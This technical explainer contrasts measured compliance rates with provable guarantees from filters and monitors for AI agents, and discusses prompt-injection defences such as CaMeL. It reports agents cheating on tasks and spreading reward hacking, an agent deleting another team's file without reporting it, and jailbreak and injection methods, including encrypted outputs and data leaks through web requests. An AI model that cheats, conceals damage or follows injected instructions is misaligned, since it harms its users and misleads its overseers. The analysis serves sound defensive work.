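# Statistical compliance rates and hard guarantees for the safety of AI outputs

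## Two ways to claim that an AI's outputs are safe

People who deploy an AI system usually have to show that it follows certain rules. For example, a chatbot must not explain how to make a nerve agent, and a coding agent must not delete another team's files. Developers can show this in two broad ways. They can run the system many times and measure how often it breaks a rule, or they can put a safeguard around the system and prove that the safeguard's design stops every breach. These methods depend on different assumptions and fail in different ways, so anyone who relies on a safety claim needs to know which method supports it.

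A company might use an agent, a language model that can act through other software as well as write text, to read its invoices, draft the payments and send them to the bank. The agent's supplier might claim both that "99.9% of its payments obeyed the rules in testing" and that "no payment above the limit can be sent". In this example, the limit is €10,000.

The 99.9% figure comes from a past test in which testers gave the agent, say, 10,000 invoices and found ten payments that broke a rule. The rules can be broad: pay the right supplier, pay the right amount, never pay twice, pay nothing without a matching order. The figure covers only those 10,000 invoices. Applying it to next year's invoices requires assuming that they will resemble the test invoices, that the agent will run with the same model and instructions, and that the testers correctly identified bad payments.

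The claim about the limit covers every possible invoice, including one written to trick the agent, because it doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. A few lines of ordinary code between the agent and the bank compare each amount with €10,000 and refuse anything larger. The claim assumes that every payment goes through that code, that the agent has no other access to the account and cannot change the limit, and that the code reads the amount in the right currency. If all of that holds, nothing the agent writes can get a larger payment through. But the code checks only the size of each payment, so it would allow a payment of €9,900 to a swindler, or two payments of €6,000 that together settle one invoice for €12,000.

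### Policies, guarantees and filters

A *policy* is a rule that forbids certain outputs or actions, and a *violation* is an output or action that the policy forbids. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats a policy as the set of all forbidden outputs. Under this stricter definition, "Don't send fraudulent payments" is not yet a policy, because nobody has settled which of all possible payments count as fraudulent.

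The *compliance rate* is the share of outputs that satisfy the policy over a stated set of inputs. The payment agent's compliance rate was 99.9% over 10,000 test invoices, so its observed violation rate was 0.1%.

A *statistical guarantee* is a stronger claim, a proved bound on how often violations occur, given assumptions about where the inputs come from. Suppose the 10,000 test invoices were independent random draws from the same stream of invoices that the agent will process in use. Then, by a standard calculation, ten violations in 10,000 put the true violation rate below about 0.17%, with 95% confidence. This means that if testers repeatedly drew fresh samples and computed a bound from each, at least 95% of those bounds would hold. Without the assumption about how the invoices were drawn, the test results don't justify the 0.17% bound.

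A *hard guarantee* is a proof that no violation can pass, given stated assumptions about the system and the policy. It usually comes from a filter, a piece of software that looks at each output and either blocks it or lets it through. Amer and colleagues call this a guard, and they define three properties it can have:

- A filter is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output that the model can produce, whatever the prompt.
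- It is *permissive* if it passes every permitted output.
- It is *exact* if it is both sound and permissive.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a filter that blocks everything is sound. The payment agent's supplier could guarantee that no fraudulent payment will ever leave the company by blocking all payments, but then the staff would not be paid. A claim that a filter "stops all violations" is therefore incomplete unless it also states what else the filter stops. Amer and colleagues add that the permitted outputs a cautious filter blocks may include warnings or remedies that people need to stay safe.

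An exact filter is easy to build for the €10,000 limit, because a program can compare two numbers without error. An exact filter for fraud is harder to build. A filter could allow payments only to forty suppliers that the company has vetted, which is sound if all forty are honest, but it would also block payments to every honest new supplier. No exact filter can exist for some policies, because no algorithm can decide which outputs they forbid.

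Even an exact filter enforces only the policy as written. The limit policy permits the swindler's €9,900, so an exact filter has to let it through.

### From a rate per output to a risk per deployment

A violation rate of 0.1% sounds small, and whether it is small depends on how many payments the agent sends. Write ε for the probability that a single output is a violation. The probability that one output obeys the policy is then 1 − ε. If the outputs are independent, the probability that all n of them obey is (1 − ε)^n, so the chance of at least one violation in n outputs is

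1 − (1 − ε)^n.

If each output has probability ε of violating a rule, n outputs contain nε violations on average. At ε = 0.1%, and if violations are independent, an agent that sends 100 payments has about a 10% chance of at least one violation. The chance is 63% with 1,000 payments and above 99.99% with 10,000.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a much lower rate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a million times and answers a million queries a day gives one harmful answer a day on average. If ε is the rate of harmful answers and n is the number of queries, the chance of no harmful answers is (1 − ε)^n, which is close to e^(−nε). The chance of at least one on any given day is therefore about 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. Their footnote approximates this chance as nε, which is 1 here, but that approximation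 works well only when nε is far below 1. By the exponential formula, a developer needs a rate of about one in a hundred million to keep the chance of any violation in a million outputs below 1%.

The formula assumes that one violation does not make another more likely, which can be badly wrong for groups of agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those who saw a cheat that had gained acceptance cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. No single ε describes such a system, because a rate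 measured on agents working alone would be far too low for agents that read each other's work.

An average violation rate also doesn't show whether violations cluster. If a fault occurs on one day in 1,000 and causes 1,000 violations that day, the average is one violation a day, the same as in the independent case above. But 999 days in 1,000 have no violations, and the violations on the remaining day may together be disastrous.

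Under a hard guarantee ε is zero, so the chance of a violation stays zero however large n gets. This makes hard guarantees useful for systems that run at scale. The remaining risk is that the proof's assumptions are false. For example, if a software update opens a second route to the bank that skips the limit check, the proof no longer applies to the system, and every oversized payment on that route goes through.

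### One table of measured rates

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, is a current example of claims made by counting. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. The benchmark scores each of 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

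| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These results can help a company choose a model, because all the models faced the same scenarios and the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too wide to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

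Smaller differences between the rates are less reliable. Faisal gives the interval around Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% as 1.2% to 7.8%. An agent that does 500 tasks a day could therefore cheat anywhere from 6 to 39 times a day, even if the rate carried over perfectly from the test. The top of the interval also nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%, which is itself uncertain, so the order of those two models could well be wrong.

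An average over scenarios can also hide a high rate in one of them. An agent that cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, but a deployer whose work resembles that one scenario would face a rate of 20%. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which are a better guide than the average. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this makes it harder for deployers to judge how closely the tests match their work.

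Compliance rates also depend on the instructions a model receives. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% with a plain prompt to 8.5% with one that listed the prohibited behaviours and threatened failure. Four models cheated more when instructed not to. A measured rate therefore applies only to a model with a particular prompt and set of tools, so a deployer who writes a new prompt is, strictly speaking, using a system that nobody has measured.

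Finally, cheating counts towards a measured rate only if someone or something detects it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to review agents' reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. Kouremetis reports that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, whereas his own audit found it in 37.1% of successful runs under the plain prompt. The different denominators explain part of the gap, but the larger figure could not have been predicted from the smaller one.

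### How often, how bad, and who chooses the inputs

A single percentage can measure at most how often a model's outputs are harmful, and only if its unit is stated. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When they took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, the model answered harmfully on 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. The lower rate is relevant to a user who asks once, and the higher rate to a user who can ask repeatedly.

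A compliance rate does not reflect how severe each violation is. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent was assigned to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. That run counts as one violation, the same as a run with a trivial shortcut. The payment agent's ten violations in testing might be ten duplicate payments of €40, which a phone call can reverse, or they might include €9,900 that cannot be recovered.

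Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* provides some rough evidence on severity. It collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported in public posts. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% (121 incidents) as irreversible or critical. Nobody verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about a wiped database than about a small slip, so the true share of severe cases may well be lower. The collection also doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong, so it can't be used to calculate how often violations occur. Still, it suggests that most violations do little harm and a few do a lot, in which case the average violation rate mostly reflects the less harmful ones.

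The claim in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, has some support. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. This is a good reason to distrust a model with a high cheating rate, but it does not show how to convert a rate of 4.1% on ordinary chores into a probability of losing a large sum.

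The source of the inputs matters most for a system with something worth stealing. Gray Swan's cheating benchmark uses ordinary tasks, in which nobody tries to make the agent fail. In its public contest of November 2026, 4,508 people tried to break the safeguards of the competing models. They sent 5.7 million messages in twelve days and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The hardest model to break failed in 0.3% of attempts. But attackers can try again, and by the formula above, 1,000 independent attempts at that rate have a 95% chance of at least one success. Attackers also differ in skill. Only 1,179 of the contestants, about a quarter, succeeded at all, so a skilled attacker will beat the average rate.

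Rankings can also change with the attacker. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, although they trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models on cheating. The weakest model against prompt injection, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, had a 94.3% chance of being compromised within 15 attacks. If those attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 17% chance of success.

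Someone could hide such instructions in an invoice. The 99.9% measured on honest test invoices is almost no evidence of how the agent would handle forged ones. The €10,000 limit holds no matter who writes the invoice, but a forger who knows about it will ask for €9,999. Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule about meaning or effect include a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary. For the payment agent, that could mean promising at most two rule-breaking payments per 1,000 on invoices from existing suppliers when nobody is trying to deceive it, and giving a separate figure for invoices from someone who is.

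## When a filter can block every forbidden output

A few lines of code can enforce the €10,000 payment limit exactly. In November 2026 Amer and colleagues proved which other policies a filter can enforce exactly. If a model can produce any string of text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm can correctly determine in finitely many steps whether the policy forbids any given string. Decidability depends only on the policy, so better engineering cannot produce an exact filter for an undecidable one. Using a language model as the filter doesn't help either, because a language model is also an algorithm.

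### The proof in words

Half of the proof is simple. If an algorithm can decide whether any given output complies with the policy, it can serve as the exact filter by checking each output and blocking the forbidden ones.

For the other half, suppose that an exact filter exists. An algorithm can then use it to decide whether the policy forbids a given string. The filter needs a prompt as well as an output, and its verdict is reliable only if the model could have produced that output from that prompt. The algorithm therefore works through all combinations of prompts and random choices in a fixed order, running the model on each, until the string comes out. This search always ends because the model can produce any string. The algorithm then gives the prompt and the string to the filter, and the filter's verdict is the answer. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but it is still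 an algorithm that decides the policy. If the policy is undecidable, no such algorithm exists, so neither does an exact filter.

Every filter for an undecidable policy misjudges infinitely many outputs. If a filter misjudged only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of them and reverse the verdict on each. The patched filter would then be exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A sound filter never passes a forbidden output, so its infinitely many mistakes are all permitted outputs that it blocks.

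Amer and colleagues also showed that making random choices does not get around this, because a filter that does so is still wrong at least half the time on some output. They showed too that if a policy forbids infinitely many strings, no algorithm that checks a filter's code for soundness works on every filter. People can still prove that particular filters are sound, but since a buyer has no universal test, the supplier has to provide a proof for the filter it delivers.

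### Banned phrases and programs that delete files

A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy. A simple program can read the text once, taking one step per character, and report whether it contains any phrase on the list. The program can also use some context, for example by banning a word unless a particular second word comes straight after it. An exact filter for such a list is easy to build, though a paraphrase will get past it without breaking the rule.

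The rule "Never output a program that deletes files when run" is undecidable, although it sounds just as definite. This is because of the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program D that reads another program's text, uses the algorithm to check whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop exactly if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction.

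An exact filter for file deletion would solve the halting problem. For any program P, we can write a new program that first simulates P without touching any files and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when P stops, so a filter that could always determine whether the new program deletes files would also determine whether P stops. The argument applies to any model that can write every program of this form, even if it can't produce every string.

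*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the argument to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The original theorem judges programs by the results they return. Amer and colleagues proved a version for the actions a program takes, because a program can delete every file on a disk and never return a result. Neither version applies to properties of how a program is written, or to what it does within a fixed number of steps. A small change in the wording of a policy can therefore make it decidable or undecidable:

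| The policy forbids | Exact filter? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text containing a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | One pass through the text settles it |
| False statements of arithmetic that use only addition | Yes | An algorithm can decide which are true |
| False statements of arithmetic that use addition and multiplication | No | Follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem |
| Programs that delete a file within their first million steps | Yes | Run the program for a million steps |
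| Programs that ever delete a file | No | Rice's theorem |

A sound filter for file deletion is still possible. It could run each program on its intended input in a sealed test environment for up to a million steps, and pass only programs that finish in that time without deleting anything. It would block every harmless program that needs longer. Raising the limit to a billion steps would let more of these through but still block infinitely many. A company that only wants short scripts may not mind. An exact filter is possible again if, for every program the model writes, a computer can work out from the text a number of steps within which the program is certain to stop. The filter can then run each program to the end and see whether it deletes anything.

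Another idea is to replace the filter with a model that writes only safe programs, but this has a similar limit. A procedure that runs all programs side by side will eventually find each one that deletes a file, but no procedure can list exactly the programs that never do. Any such model must therefore leave out infinitely many safe programs.

It's less clear how far these results extend to ordinary prose. In *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) applied Rice's theorem to filtering model outputs before Amer and colleagues did, and concluded that judging text by its meaning is undecidable. Their proof supports this only for text that describes programs, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. Amer and colleagues' proof covers messages to a recipient who carries out any encoded program perfectly, with unlimited time and memory, and they warn that it is not a theorem about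 persuasion. Nobody has shown that the rule "never explain how to make a nerve agent" is undecidable and, like the ban on fraudulent payments, it is not yet precise enough to count as a policy.

### Stopping actions as they happen

A filter that reads a program has to predict what the program will do, whereas a *monitor* observes the program's actions as it runs and can stop it before any action. Amer and colleagues proved that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can determine whether the actions so far, plus the next one, break the policy.

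For file deletion this is easy, because the monitor only has to check whether the next action is a deletion. If a program is written to simulate P and then delete a file, it never reaches the deletion unless P stops, and if P does stop, the monitor blocks the deletion. This works without determining in advance whether P stops. So a monitor can enforce "delete no files" exactly, although no filter can pick out exactly the programs that would break the rule.

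This guarantee holds only if someone specifies the forbidden actions as definite commands, and the monitor sees every action and can stop each one in time. A rule that names only the delete command would let a program overwrite a file with blanks, which also destroys the contents.

A monitor can also enforce rules about sequences of actions. For example, it could keep a running total for each invoice to stop an agent from getting around the €10,000 limit by splitting a payment in two. Amer and colleagues conclude that, where exact enforcement matters, it is better to control an agent's actions at the edge of the system than to judge the text that requests them. Working systems that monitor agents operate this way.

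Monitors lose this advantage when the harm lies in text that the system gives to someone. Suppose an agent emails someone a program, and the policy forbids sending programs that delete files. The monitor can detect the send command, but it also has to determine whether the attached program deletes files, which is the same undecidable question a filter faces. A second monitor on the recipient's computer could block the deletion. But no monitor can block the actions of a person who has read instructions for a weapon in this way, so a chatbot's safeguards have to assess the text itself.

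### Why infinitely many mistakes can be rare

The theorem is about how many strings a filter misjudges, so it sets no minimum on how often the filter is wrong in use. Amer and colleagues show this with a finite list of outputs that together make up more than 99.9% of what a model produces. A filter that passes only the permitted outputs on the list would never pass a forbidden output, and it would block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Such a filter exists for every policy, including undecidable ones, because its infinitely many mistakes all fall on strings that the model hardly ever produces. But someone has to know the right verdict for every string on the list, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can supply the verdicts for every possible list.

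Real models also stop at some maximum length, so they cannot produce every string. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models write in), there are 10^5,000 possible outputs of exactly 1,000 tokens. That number is finite, so a table with the correct verdict for each output would be an exact filter. The table would be too large to write down, but a much shorter program might give the same verdicts, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. For an undecidable policy, Amer and colleagues do rule out a general method that takes any length limit and produces the exact filter for it. Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to computers with limited memory, but they point to virus detection as evidence that judging a program's behaviour is hard in practice.

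Glukhov and colleagues also give an argument that does cover outputs of limited length. If the model can encode its answers in any way a user asks, and the filter doesn't know which code the user holds, then any innocent text could encode a forbidden one. The filter must therefore block everything or pass everything. This is consistent with the lookup table, which enforces a fixed set of strings, because the policy here depends on what the reader can decode.

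The argument is weaker than it looks for custom-made codes. A code book that turns a pancake recipe into instructions for a bomb must already contain most of those instructions, so its owner learns little from the model. The argument is more worrying for ordinary ciphers, because a short key can decode any message. Glukhov and colleagues report that GPT-4-turbo gave unsafe answers in encrypted form, and that other models did not identify them as harmful. A filter could block everything that looks encrypted, but it would also block some harmless text.

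A low average error rate also offers little protection if an attacker chooses the inputs. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss. If attackers make up a share *a* of all uses, get a forbidden output past the filter with probability *s*, and cause a loss of at least *L* each time they succeed, then the expected loss per use is at least *a* × *s* × *L*. For example, if one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 3% of those attacks succeed and each success costs €1 million, the expected loss is at least €3 per use. The filter's accuracy on everyone else's requests doesn't affect this bound, but a sound filter reduces it to zero, because it blocks every forbidden output and so makes *s* zero.

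### Filters that exist but take too long to run

An exact filter is useless if it takes too long to check each output. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models no efficient filter exists.

Their main result, which concerns filters on prompts, relies on *time-lock puzzles*, a cryptographic tool from 1996. A time-lock puzzle hides a message so that anyone can create the puzzle quickly but nobody can open it without a set amount of computing. Opening the original version takes a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. The creator has a shortcut because they know two secret prime numbers. If a harmful request is hidden in such a puzzle, a model with enough computing time can open it, but a much faster filter cannot tell that the puzzle is there.

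Roughly, the theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. So if such a filter accepts nearly all the innocent prompts, it must also accept nearly all the harmful ones.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse) exist. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it.
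- The filter has much less computing time than the model. This is often realistic, since companies want their filters to be cheap. Llama Guard 4, a filter model from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models it might protect.
- The filter's designers can test the model on prompts of their choice, but the filter cannot use the model's internal weights once it is running.
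- The filter must accept innocent prompts, and there must be a great many different ones. A bank's assistant that accepts only forty fixed requests is outside the theorem.

Filtering is harder if the model cooperates with the attacker. Ball and colleagues show that a model and a user who share a secret key can get past every filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for efficient computation, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist. Another version uses a public key that the filter can also see, provided public-key encryption is secure.

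The result also covers output filters, even those that run longer than the model. But in this case the harm becomes apparent only as the output takes effect in the world, after far more computing than the filter can do. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company drop certain kinds of client. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in the output. This is true of the €10,000 limit, so their result does not apply to it.

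The biggest reservation about these theorems is that they concern specially constructed models. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the model in its main proof behaves in a contrived way. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside regulator who cannot inspect a model has to be ready for any model, including a contrived one. This is a good argument for giving auditors access to a model's weights, but it is less relevant to a developer that filters its own model and knows how it was trained.

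In the final version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. The theorems show that a much weaker filter fails for some models, which is not enough to establish that conclusion. They leave open whether a filter with the same computing time as the model and access to its weights would succeed, and they don't give the error rate of any filter on a model now in use.

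### Two arguments that borrow from Gödel

Two other papers claim limits on AI safety that hold regardless of computing power. Both adapt a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974 about *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can print it.

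Chaitin proved that any fixed, reliable system of proof has a limit *n* such that it cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above *n*. If it could do this for every *n*, a short program could search through all its proofs until it found one showing that some string has complexity above *n*, then print that string. For large *n*, this program would be much shorter than *n*, so the string's complexity would be below *n*, contradicting the proof.

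Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies this to a record of an AI system's input, its output and the policy. Hasan correctly proves that, once *n* is large enough, no fixed system can prove the combined statement "this record complies with the policy and has complexity above *n*". Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above a given complexity. That doesn't follow, because the unprovable part is the statement about complexity, which a safety check doesn't need to prove.

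The payment limit is a counterexample. The record of a payment can be arbitrarily complex, because an invoice can be as long and irregular as anyone likes. But a verifier only has to compare one amount with €10,000 to certify that the payment obeys the limit.

Hasan recommends that each output carry a proof of compliance that a simple program can check. This can be a good design, because checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer it, because the theorem also applies to a fixed program that checks attached proofs.

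The other argument has had more attention because it comes from a scientist at NIST, the US standards agency. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) sets out to prove that some harmful prompts will evade any set of safeguards. NIST itself announced the result in June 2026, quoting Vassilev's claim that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

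A filter can sometimes block every forbidden prompt even when all of the proof's conditions hold. For example, a rule against every prompt that contains the word "bomb" meets those conditions, since there are infinitely many such prompts, and a word search catches them all. The proof shows, as Chaitin did, that for some forbidden prompts the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than *n*" is true but no checker can verify it. But a filter only has to determine whether the policy forbids a prompt, and the proof never shows that this is hard. In fact, the proof's search procedure goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which already assumes that a program can recognise them.

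Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. This version has the same gap and another one. Chaitin's argument works only when *n* is large compared with the checker's length. But if the number of possible prompts is finite, then beyond some *n* the statement about program length is false for all of them, so there may be no true statement left that the checker fails to verify. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem, reasoning that no checker can verify a false statement. For any fixed policy on finitely many prompts, a lookup table of verdicts is again an exact filter in principle.

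Even so, NIST sensibly advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, update their safeguards as they find them, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The case for this advice comes from experience, including the many successful attacks in Gray Swan's contest.

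## Enforcing rules on an agent's actions and data

The €10,000 payment limit holds whatever the model writes, because ordinary software enforces it. Developers can build other hard guarantees the same way, with software that enforces rules while the model is writing, when it calls a tool, or whenever data passes between parts of the system.

An email agent for Alice, who runs a small firm, might be able to read her inbox, search her files and send messages in her name. Anyone can email Alice, so anyone can send the model hidden instructions. Developers can train the model to ignore such instructions or scan incoming mail for them, but neither gives a guarantee. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

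### Removing forbidden tokens before the model chooses

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Constrained decoding* adds a step before the pick. A program looks at the text so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a string that a *grammar*, a set of formal rules, allows. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(v) is the model's probability for token v, the new probability of an allowed token is

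q(v) = p(v) / (the sum of p(w) over all w in A).

The grammar for Alice's agent might require every output to be either "no action" or a send command with a recipient, a subject and a body, where the recipient has to be in her address book. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that this works. At each step, the model can add only tokens that keep the text a possible beginning of an allowed string, so if it finishes, the whole string is allowed. If it reaches its length limit before finishing, the software must throw away the fragment. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) adds the condition that the program computing the allowed tokens must be exact.

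If these conditions hold, no hidden instruction can make the agent write to an address outside the book. But the grammar doesn't ensure that the agent picks the right address or that the body is true. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that this kind of constraint controls form but not content.

Removing tokens can also change the model's choices for the worse. Suppose the model begins the recipient's name with "An" 60% of the time and with "Bo" 40% of the time. After "An", it writes Anton 99% of the time and Anna 1% of the time. After "Bo", it always writes Bob. Anna and Bob are in the address book, but Anton isn't. The software allows both beginnings but blocks Anton, so Anna receives 60% of the emails. If the software had let the model write freely and discarded every email to Anton, Anna would have received 0.6 out of every 40.6 remaining emails,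 or about 1.5%.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general formula. Let α be the total probability that the model puts on allowed tokens at a given step. Constrained decoding multiplies the probability of an allowed output by 1/α at each step. For Anna, α is 1 at the first step and 0.01 at the second, so her probability rises a hundredfold, from 0.6% to 60%. Here the constraint turned a forbidden email to a stranger into a permitted email to the wrong colleague. Including "no action" in the grammar doesn't help in this case, because the model has already begun to write a name.

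The effect of constraints on output quality depends on the task. The survey reports that Geng and colleagues (2023) got much better results with a grammar than without one on language tasks that need structured answers. It also warns that strict constraints can remove reasoning that would have led the model to a correct answer.

### Checking each action before it happens

A *reference monitor* is a trusted program that every tool call has to pass through. Suppose the agent asks to send a file to a project mailing list. Before the call runs, the monitor looks up the list, finds that two of its fourteen members are outside the firm, and checks whether the file is confidential. It compares the call's effect with the policy and with a record of the agent's earlier actions, then allows the call, blocks it or asks Alice. The grammar would have allowed this message because the list's address is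 in the address book. As explained earlier, a monitor can enforce a rule exactly if an algorithm can determine whether the next action would break it.

Dongol worked out what such monitors can guarantee for a series of small agents, many of which handle email. In this model, the agent fixes a plan from Alice's request before it reads anything untrusted, and the attacker can make the language model follow instructions in any email it reads. Dongol compares the agent with a *reference agent*, which has the same plan and monitor but never follows instructions in emails. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker could also learn everything it reveals from the reference agent.

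This definition allows for disclosures that Alice wants. If she has told the agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an attacker who gets the calendar through a hidden instruction has not caused a leak, because he could have gotten it by asking for a meeting. A hidden instruction that obtains a password reset code does cause a leak, because the reference agent would never send the code.

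In one example, an agent looks up Alice's account number, then reads an email and summarises it for her. If the agent can also fetch web pages, an instruction hidden in the email could leak the account number by making the agent request a page whose address contains it. The monitor can prevent this by withdrawing the web tool as soon as the agent reads the email. Dongol proved more generally that every plan is secure in this sense if the monitor withdraws every tool that a hidden instruction could call, at or before the first untrusted read, and never restores any of them. If the monitor withdraws them later, an injected call can run first.

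The theorem assumes that each hidden instruction triggers a single call, that neither secrets nor the monitor's replies affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. A computer has checked the proof.

The drawback is that an agent which loses its send tool after reading an email can't reply to it. Dongol points out that the security definition doesn't account for this loss, because even a monitor that refuses everything counts as secure.

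Asking Alice for approval keeps the send tool available, but the protection depends on what she approves. If she approves sending "a message", a hidden instruction can make the agent use her approval to send a different message containing private data, and her own reply then never goes out. If she approves the exact recipient and text, the attacker can learn only a little, from the timing. But she then has to read every message, which is much of the work she wanted to hand over.

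A monitor that checks only tools and addresses also misses many attacks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that where outgoing mail is permitted, an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible email. To block this, the monitor must also check where the text of the message came from.

### Tracking where data came from

*Information-flow control* attaches a label to every value in a program, recording where the value came from and who may read it. When the program combines two values, the result carries both labels. A policy can then require, for example, that no untrusted data influences who receives an email.

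Language models make this difficult because anything in a model's context can affect anything it writes next. Once the agent has read one email from a stranger, all its later output must be labeled "untrusted", and a strict policy would block nearly everything. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, so that the one that decides what to do never reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) combined this idea with labels in a system called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning).

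Suppose Alice writes, "Find the delivery date in the supplier's latest email and send it to Bob." CaMeL would handle this as follows:

1. A planning model reads Alice's request, and nothing else, and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the date and sends it to Bob.
2. An interpreter runs the program and labels the email's text as coming from the supplier.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns a date. It has no tools. The date inherits the email's label.
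4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the labels. Bob's address came from Alice, so it can serve as the recipient. The date is untrusted, but the policy allows untrusted text in the body if Bob may read it.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward Alice's inbox, the planning model never reads it, and the quarantined model has no way to carry it out. At worst, the quarantined model returns a false date, which the agent sends to Bob. The labels correctly show that the date came from the supplier, but not whether it is true. A dishonest supplier could achieve the same result by writing a false date.

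Keeping the two models apart isn't enough if untrusted data determines where a message goes. Alice might ask the agent to send the minutes to "the address in Carol's last email". The plan is harmless, but anyone who can forge an email from Carol can choose the recipient. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the labels are meant to prevent this. CaMeL checks them at the tool call and can refuse an address that came from an email, but it would then also refuse a genuine address from Carol.

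### A proof about the program that runs the agent

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two kinds of leak that CaMeL's labels can miss. First, if a program changes a variable only when a secret has a certain value, an unchanged variable reveals that the secret doesn't have that value. CaMeL misses this because it raises the variable's label only when the change happens. Second, CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that the labels don't cover. Whether a check blocks a run can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough retries can reveal all of it.

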